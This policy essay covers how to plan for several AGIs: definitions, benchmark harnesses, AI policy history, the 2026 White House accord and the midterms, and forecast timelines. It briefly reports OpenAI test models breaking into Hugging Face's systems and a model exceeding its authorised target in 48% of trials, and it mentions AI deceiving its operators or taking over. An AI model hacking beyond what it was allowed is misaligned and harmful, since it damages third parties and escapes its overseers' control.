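# Planning now for the arrival of several artificial general intelligences

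## What AGI means and what planning for several of them involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Cognitive tasks are mental ones, like drafting a contract or learning a new piece of software, and most definitions leave physical work out. Superintelligence means something stronger, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a much looser use of the words.)

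Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Several companies are now working towards AGI at the same time. In September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Companies like these, which train the most capable models, are called frontier developers.

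Planning for AGI means deciding in advance who will do what if such systems arrive. A plan for several of them also has to allow for the possibility that they have different owners.

### Three ways of defining AGI

The most familiar approach defines AGI by the range of tasks a system can do. Legg described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) noted in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this description doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

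*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify both the person an AGI must match and the tasks it must do. The person is a well-educated adult, and the tasks come from the tests psychologists use on people, sorted into ten areas such as working memory, mathematics and speed. Each area counts for 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are out of date, but the method still shows how a definition based on a range of tasks can be made specific.

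Hendrycks and colleagues exclude from their definition the specialised know-how that earns people a living, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation. A model could score well below 100% because it lacks long-term memory and still do much of the work in an insurance office.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten mental faculties and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would report where the system falls in the human range on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score. They expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world work, though they acknowledge that the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs evidence.

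Economic definitions test a system against paid work instead of an exam. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to what a labour or finance ministry needs to know, because wages and tax receipts depend on it. Morris and colleagues see two difficulties. Some intelligent activity has no clear price. And if the definition requires machines to actually replace workers, it can't be met until employers use the systems, which law, custom or ethics may prevent even when the systems are good enough. A government that waited for this kind of proof would start preparing for job losses only after they had begun.

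Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI in levels, grading a system by depth (how well it performs compared with people who have the relevant skill) and breadth (whether it does one narrow job or a wide range of non-physical tasks). The levels for general systems are as follows.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Where rival definitions of AGI fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | The claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI |
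| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's definition |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Superintelligence |

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind. The risks also differ by level. Morris and colleagues expect most of the risk below the Expert level to come from how people use the systems. They associate Expert with mass job displacement, and the top two levels with systems that might deceive the people running them.

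A ministry cannot simply look up the current level, however. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging and no system as Competent, but they did not settle which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* to classifying systems as either narrow or general. They think breadth comes in degrees and use five steps instead.

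More evidence about the machines will probably not settle any of this. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against the main families of definition. The claim was supported only under the performance definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on workers replaced, and it was not supported under those based on human-style test batteries, levels or learning new skills. One author did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a finding. Still, the definitions do differ widely. One of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires performing every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, which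 is far above "about as well as people can".

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

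The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model must rely on its own written notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long sessions. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

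OpenAI wrote on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. A table on the page compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the harness. But the two scores came from different harnesses, as the technology news site TNW explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

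Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. ARC Prize called Astra's result in the games a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and games with fixed rules and definite endings cover only a small part of that. The two sides agree on what Astra did in the games but disagree about the term AGI.

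Results on other tests are also mixed. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with Sol's 18.1%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, Astra scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 and ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. How much Astra improves on Sol therefore depends on the job. OpenAI also says that Astra can fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. A tax authority would want to know how often the draft is correct and what it costs, and deciding whether Astra is an AGI would not help it find out.

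A second reason to keep the declaration of AGI out of public plans is that the people making it may have a financial stake in it. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave Microsoft certain exclusive rights until AGI. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition and the process had not changed. Willison, a software developer who has traced the AGI clause on his blog, reports that it ended in April 2026. If a government had tied its preparations to the panel's verdict, the two companies could have removed that signal by private agreement.

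So plans should depend on what systems can do. Planners can use triggers, which are measurable signs, agreed in advance, that set off actions also agreed in advance. Astra's two scores suggest that a trigger should name the harness as well as the test and require repeat testing after a model's release, because a new harness can raise a score without a new model. Claude Opus 5, for instance, had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW notes that it completed all the levels with a harness made by Nvidia. Someone other than the developer should run the test. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five published figures had changed after the page went up.

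Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole assembled system, though they concede that this is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. That is a problem for a theory of intelligence but hardly for a labour ministry, since both workers and machines will use tools on the job.

Choosing which capabilities to watch also takes judgement, and Aguilera Briones is right that whoever sets the criterion gains power by doing so. Where a law or contract already uses the word AGI, some institution has to decide what it means. But officials and citizens can actually debate whether 80% or 90% accuracy on benefit claims should trigger a review.

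### Agents, copies and the meaning of "several"

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or payments. A person states the goal, and a program called the harness passes it to the model with a description of the current situation. The model produces an action, such as a click or a search. The harness carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and this loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. In OpenAI's demonstration of Astra, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

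Morris and colleagues grade a system's autonomy separately from its ability. Their autonomy scale runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, by which they mean a fully autonomous system. (Most people now use "agent" more loosely, to include systems that still stop to ask permission.) Greater ability makes the higher grades possible but not compulsory, so a hospital could buy a very capable system and use it only as a consultant. Even after the technology exists, planners will still have to decide how much autonomy to give it.

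Copying is the feature with the least precedent among human workers. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, known as its weights. Any data centre with the file and suitable chips can run the model, and thousands of copies can work at the same time. Each copy has its own instructions, task and notes, and the copies share no memory unless somebody connects them. Astra's customers, for example, can use it simultaneously through ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. An employer that needs more copies of a model needs only chips, electricity and the money to pay for them, whereas a country that needs more nurses waits years for them to train. Because the copies have the same weights, they also share any flaws in those weights, so the same mistake can appear in thousands of offices at once.

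"Several AGIs" means more than one AGI-level system at work at the same time. They may be rivals from different companies or states, copies of one model, or a network of agents. This includes patchwork AGI, in which the group has a general ability that no member has alone. The opposite case is one dominant system, where that system, or whoever controls it, gains a lasting lead over all the others.

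### What counts as planning

People often confuse planning with three other activities that overlap with it, one of which is regulation. A labour ministry is planning when it decides this year which office will pay emergency income support, from which budget and on whose signature, if AI agents pass an agreed test of clerical work. That decision doesn't prohibit anything. A law that requires frontier developers to report serious accidents to a public authority, and fines them if they don't, is regulation. A plan may lead to such a law or include a draft of one, but many plans need no new rules for AI.

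Forecasting estimates what will happen and when. In an expert survey cited by Aguilera Briones, for example, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047. Unlike a forecast, a plan can succeed even if its date is wrong, provided the office can pay when the time comes.

Technical safety work tries to make the AI systems themselves behave as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Success in this work would make some emergencies less likely, but it would not help a bookkeeper whose employer has switched to an AI agent that behaves as intended.

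Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order. If the income-support office needs two years to rebuild its payment software, the lead time is two years, whatever anyone believes about AGI. A low-regret measure costs little, or pays for itself, even if AGI comes late or never. The new payment software might well be one, since it would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

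Governments and publics have to decide whether to plan now, whom to plan for, and what the plan should contain. Some people think it is premature to prepare for something nobody can define, and others would rather prevent AGI than prepare for it. Tying plans to capabilities partly answers the first objection but not the second. Planners also have to consider whom the plan is for, because an office worker, a hospital patient and a country with no frontier developer of its own stand to gain and lose different things. The plan itself should cover who does the work, which signs would trigger it, what rules apply to agents that act among people, and how to maintain incomes and public services.

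## How AI became a matter for public policy

Engineers can measure how often an AI agent breaks into a computer it should leave alone, and with enough work they can usually bring the number down. But there are some questions they can't settle, however good they get at their jobs:

- How much risk may a company impose on people outside it?
- Who may accept that risk on those people's behalf?
- Who gets the gains, and in what shares?
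- Who restrains the competitors, if each would slow down only if the others did?

Governments already answer versions of these questions for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. For AI, they have only recently begun to try.

### What engineers can and cannot settle

Suppose a frontier developer wants to release a new agent, and its engineers estimate a 1% chance that the agent will cause a serious incident within a year, such as shutting down the computers of a region's hospitals for a week. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has a long record of accidents with such agents, but suppose it is right. The company expects to earn $2 billion from the release, and an incident would cost patients, hospitals and taxpayers $50 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The expected gain is four times that, so the company might conclude that it should release the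 agent.

That calculation lets a dollar earned by the company make up for a dollar lost by a patient, and the patients never agreed to this. It also treats a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million, though people who buy insurance pay extra to avoid that kind of gamble. And if the company is worth less than $50 billion, it couldn't pay the full damages even if a court ordered it to. More engineering might halve the risk but take, say, six months longer. Somebody would then have to decide whether the delay was worth it, which is the same kind of decision with less at stake.

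Safety regulators deal with this by choosing a limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that industries should expose workers to a risk of death of no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year, and members of the public to no more than about 1 in 10,000. The limit for workers is ten times higher because they get wages and have some say in the matter, and a plant's neighbours don't. This is a judgement about consent and fairness rather than a scientific finding. Officials published it, and a later government can change it.

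A surgeon can ask a patient for consent, but an AI developer in San Francisco can't ask everyone whose bank or hospital its agents might damage. Someone has to decide for them, and elected governments have the best claim to do so, though a patient in Norway can't vote in California. Six governments and ten AI companies acknowledged part of this problem in November 2026, when they agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

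Some company heads have given much higher odds than 1%. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, where the chance of death with one bullet in a six-shot revolver is 1 in 6, slightly lower than Amodei's figure. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about the whole future of AI rather than a measurement of any one model. Even if he could prove it correct, that wouldn't show that he or anyone else may take the risk on other people's behalf.

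The total risk rises with the number of developers. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious incident every year, the chance of at least one incident is about 5% in the first year and about 40% over ten years. Each company could truthfully report that it had kept its own annual risk to 1%. Unless a public body takes on the job, no one is responsible for calculating the combined risk and deciding whether it is too high.

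Dividing the gains is a simpler case. If an agent does the work of a hundred bookkeepers at a tenth of the cost, the savings can go to the company's owners, its customers, the treasury or the bookkeepers. The agent works equally well whoever gets the money, so nobody can work out how to divide it by testing the agent.

Whether competing AI developers will show restraint depends on what they want. If two developers would both like to slow down so that safety testing can catch up, but each would rather race than slow down alone, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each needs only good evidence that the other has slowed, which independent inspectors could provide. If the prize for getting ahead is so large that each would still race even if the other slowed, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection alone won't help then, because someone has to penalize racing. A company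 that promises to slow down if its rivals do is claiming to be in an assurance game, but outsiders can't verify this from the promise, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to make the same one. In either case, competition law often forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so even willing companies may need a government's permission.

### How a problem reaches government

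An issue can be a matter of public concern for decades before any government takes it up. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some subjects get officials' attention and others don't. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

Kingdon thought that three things have to come together, and he called the moment when they do a policy window. Officials must see a bad situation as a problem they ought to act on, often because of a crash, a scandal or a number that suddenly gets worse. A workable proposal must be available, usually one that specialists have been refining for years. The politics must also be favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood. Windows tend to close quickly, and people who want a policy often keep it ready for years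 while they wait for a problem to attach it to.

His account draws on only one country and two fields of policy, and it is much better at explaining why a window opened than at predicting the next one. Reaching the agenda also doesn't guarantee a decision, and in AI policy the gap between the two has been wide.

### From Asilomar to the White House

The precedent that AI researchers most often cite comes from biology. By the early 1970s scientists could splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the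 work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and not to do the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants.

All three of Kingdon's elements were present. The scientists had identified the problem and brought a detailed proposal, and the politics were easy because a funding agency could act without Congress, which never passed a law on the subject.

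Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents studied them. After learning the biology from biologists, the residents decided that the risk was acceptable if the labs followed the national guidelines and took some extra precautions. The city made those rules law in 1977.

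Asilomar is an imperfect model for AI. Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories, so they could stop their own experiments. Most of them also depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the rules by threatening their funding. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, pay for their own research and compete for customers.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, published the first well-known open letter on AI. Stephen Hawking, Russell and thousands of others signed it, recommending more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. They asked governments for very little and proposed no laws, and few officials at the time saw a problem.

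By 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject much harder to ignore. In March the same institute published a second letter, asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No pause followed. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a joint declaration.

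The policy window, in Kingdon's terms, then partly closed in the United States. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. International agreement narrowed too. The only countries that had signed the Paris Declaration when it came out were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

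The problem became much clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. A letter by employees of AI companies appeared the same month and, like Berg's letter, came from inside the field. Berg's co-signers could suspend their own experiments, but an employee of an AI company usually can't decide whether the company trains its next model.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone. The other two proposals, which are the ones that bear on the problem of restraint, also required action by rival companies and governments.

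On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" in the administration's loose sense.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
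2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and making sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is voluntary, with no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

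The accord deals with engineering questions, and it is useful on those. Having a second team check the first is good practice in any dangerous industry. But the signatories set no level of acceptable risk, so an auditor could confirm that the controls work as intended without asking whether the public would accept the remaining danger. A committee of the company's own board has the final say on fixing problems. The four layers do not address how gains are divided or limit how fast a company may develop its models, although Amodei had asked for a slower pace only 17 days before the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

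### What voters objected to in November 2026

Five weeks later the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. The best evidence for this is an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

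Accounts differ on what the exit poll question asked about. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, and Lau and colleagues both refer to "AI and data centers", which a voter worried about superintelligence could endorse without caring about data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the exit polls as asking about "AI data centers", meaning the buildings, and so does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, which reports the network's own exit poll. The narrower reading is safer, and on that reading the 56% does not measure concern about AI in general, let alone AGI.

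Other polls also give very different impressions depending on their questions. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the people behind one such poll, describes their survey of 1,000 adults.

| Subject of the question | Poll (all 2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in the respondent's own community | Survey in Talking Points Memo, August | 65% opposed |
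| The speed of AI development | AP-NORC, September | 64% said "too fast" |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Influence on the vote for Congress | Exit poll, November | 56% said "crucial or major factor" |

The 3% and the 56% are compatible because a voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and people tend to give more weight to an issue when a pollster names it.

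Opposition to data centres grew quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that an Annenberg poll put opposition at 61% by the summer of 2026, up from 49% earlier in the year. On election day there were 41 local measures on data centres, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Voters decided against data centres in nearly all of them. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 measures that passed, Talking Points Memo 40, and Reason 39.

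The survey in Talking Points Memo also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the companies that make it, and they weren't necessarily thinking about AGI.

Still, the two concerns are related. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good, who are the majority, also opposed data centres in their communities. A resident who worries mainly about AI may only be able to vote locally on a data centre, because a town can refuse planning permission but can't set safety standards for a model that runs in another state.

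The risk for AGI planning is that Congress will act on the problem voters can see. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named protecting consumers from higher energy costs as one of his priorities, according to the Reuters report *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers permits and the electricity costs of data centres. Bills on the safety of frontier models have support in both parties, but the president opposes mandatory rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support. In late 2026, then, officials recognised the problem and there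 were many proposals, but political conditions were only partly favourable.

### Should the companies police themselves?

After signing the accord, Trump told reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for outsiders to get into. He has a point, because the people who trained a model have its weights, its logs and a good idea of where it tends to go wrong. An inspector starts with much less, and the best potential inspectors can usually earn more at AI companies.

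Legislators are also slow, and their work on AI goes out of date unusually quickly. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier task force's report. A bad law is worse than a dated report because people have to obey it. A law that applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might have missed a jump like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, which came from a change of harness and took no further training. A company can change its internal rules within a week of learning something like that, while Congress could take years to change a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, calls the accord's framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves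 other questions unanswered.

The American nuclear industry also offers a decent precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute whose members inspect one another's plants. They had good reason to be strict, since another bad accident could have ruined them all. But in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of the institute, Joseph Rees found that it worked partly because a government regulator could step in. The AI companies have the incentive to be strict, since an incident at one hurts the reputation of all, but there is no comparable federal regulator to step in.

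I would separate two claims here.

A company that knows its system well can better estimate the risk and choose controls, but that knowledge gives it no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, similarly says that competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the company ignored them. If the report is right, having knowledgeable people inside the company was not enough to make it act on their concerns.

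The developers' own requests for government involvement also weaken the case for leaving the matter to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In the autumn of 2026, many AI leaders said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, the Associated Press reports. Even the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, allows that writing its controls and audits into law might later be sensible.

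But companies sometimes ask for rules because the rules would help them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An audit that costs $10 million would barely affect a company with tens of billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. A mild federal law could override stricter state laws, and a company that has met an official standard can cite it in court if someone sues. Companies can also support regulation in general while opposing particular rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

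The rules may still be good. A large airline may gain from safety standards that its smaller rivals struggle to meet, and passengers gain from them too. But a developer's endorsement is weak evidence for a rule, and officials should look at who would pay for it, whom it would exempt and which existing laws it would replace. Most American voters also wanted the government to write new regulations for AI, according to a Reuters poll published in October 2026.

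A government can tell that it has handed these decisions back to the companies when its officials cite a developer's safety tests as proof that a risk is acceptable, or when nobody outside the industry can name the level of risk that would stop a release. It would also be a bad sign if a legislature restricted data centres and then said it had prepared for AGI.

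## Deciding whether to plan now

A government that starts preparing for AGI too early pays people to maintain plans for systems that may turn out quite differently. If it starts too late, things like payment software or a treaty won't be ready when people need them. Which mistake is worse depends mostly on how long the preparations take, how likely AGI is in a given year and how much good the preparations would do. Some critics think planning would do harm whenever it started.

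### Many decisions at once

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest argument for starting now. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends, as developers buy more chips and find cheaper ways to run each model. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But once AI systems did as much research as people, the total would grow at close to the AI rate, which they think would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

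To show what that might be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

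The danger comes from technology speeding up while people, courts and parliaments carry on at their usual pace. If everything sped up equally, leaders such as Kennedy would also think ten times as fast, and history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many of the decisions would also be hard to reverse, such as who commands an automated army, what legal rights AI systems have and who owns the resources of the solar system. Governments normally learn from their mistakes by watching what happens and amending the rules. In a compressed decade, they would have to make each big decision before seeing the results of the last one.

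This argument could fail if AI progress stalls before AI systems match human researchers, or if more research effort produces less new technology than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They concede that slow experiments would hold back fields like drug development. They think an intelligence explosion, their term for this kind of acceleration, is more likely than not by 2100 and could easily start before 2035, but these estimates are judgements.

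The evidence since then is mixed. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a faster trend than earlier models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. *When AI Builds AI* describes an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but the report concluded that it was a serious enough possibility to justify preparing immediately.

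Much of the planning doesn't depend on this argument. A bookkeeper can lose her job to an agent that is merely good at bookkeeping, even if science advances at its usual pace. The compressed century matters much more for plans about treaties, weapons and new institutions.

### What can wait for better AI

One argument against planning now is that these problems can be left to the AI systems themselves. If superintelligence turns out to be hostile and takes over, space law will not matter. If it does what people want, it should be better at space law than today's officials are. Either way, making AI safe seems to be the only thing worth working on now.

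MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying more chemists to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value, since their work will help only until the AI arrives. They think most work on nanotechnology can wait too, though they would like at least a few people to understand it.

They think a task should start now if it meets any of three conditions:

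- The problem will arise before there is AI that can help solve it.
- The chance to solve it will disappear before then.
- Work done now would bring useful AI help sooner, or get it to more of the people who need it.

A power-sharing agreement between the United States and China passes this test, unlike the hand search for drugs. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and that the winner could take everything. The two could agree beforehand to split power and resources 80 to 20 whoever wins. Each would get the same average share as without the deal, but neither would risk ending up with nothing, so both should prefer it. After one of them has won, it has no reason to share, and better AI advice can't bring back the bargain because the loser has nothing left to offer.

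But a winner who has no reason to make the deal would also have little reason to keep one made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help verify and enforce it. A deal would be even harder to reach with several AGIs, because every state or company with a chance of winning would have to sign. The example therefore shows why some remedies have to come early, but not that this one would work.

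Giving civil servants access to advanced AI is a more modest task that is also worth starting now. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to everyone else. If a department's security rules forbid an AI adviser, its minister can't use it in a crisis. Changing those rules and training the staff would take time, and would be useful even if AGI never came.

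### Counting back from the forecasts

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began about five years and three months later, in August 2026. If a government's preparations for AGI took equally long, it would have to start at least that far ahead of the forecast date for AGI to finish in time.

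Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, has about 1,800 forecasts of when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive and 1,900 for the first general AI. Its figures in the table are from October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from April and May 2026.

| Forecast | 1 in 4 chance by | Latest start | Even chance by | Latest start |
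|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | September 2026 | June 2021 | September 2027 | June 2022 |
| First general AI, Metaculus | March 2028 | December 2022 | November 2030 | August 2025 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2039 | Late 2033 | 2050 | Late 2044 |

Four of the six starting dates have already passed. The other two leave years to spare.

The forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Metaculus definition of general AI includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet. Yet a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition. An AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional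 at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the worker. Many people could lose their jobs before any system met that standard.

The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%) and doesn't reach 50% until roughly 2058.

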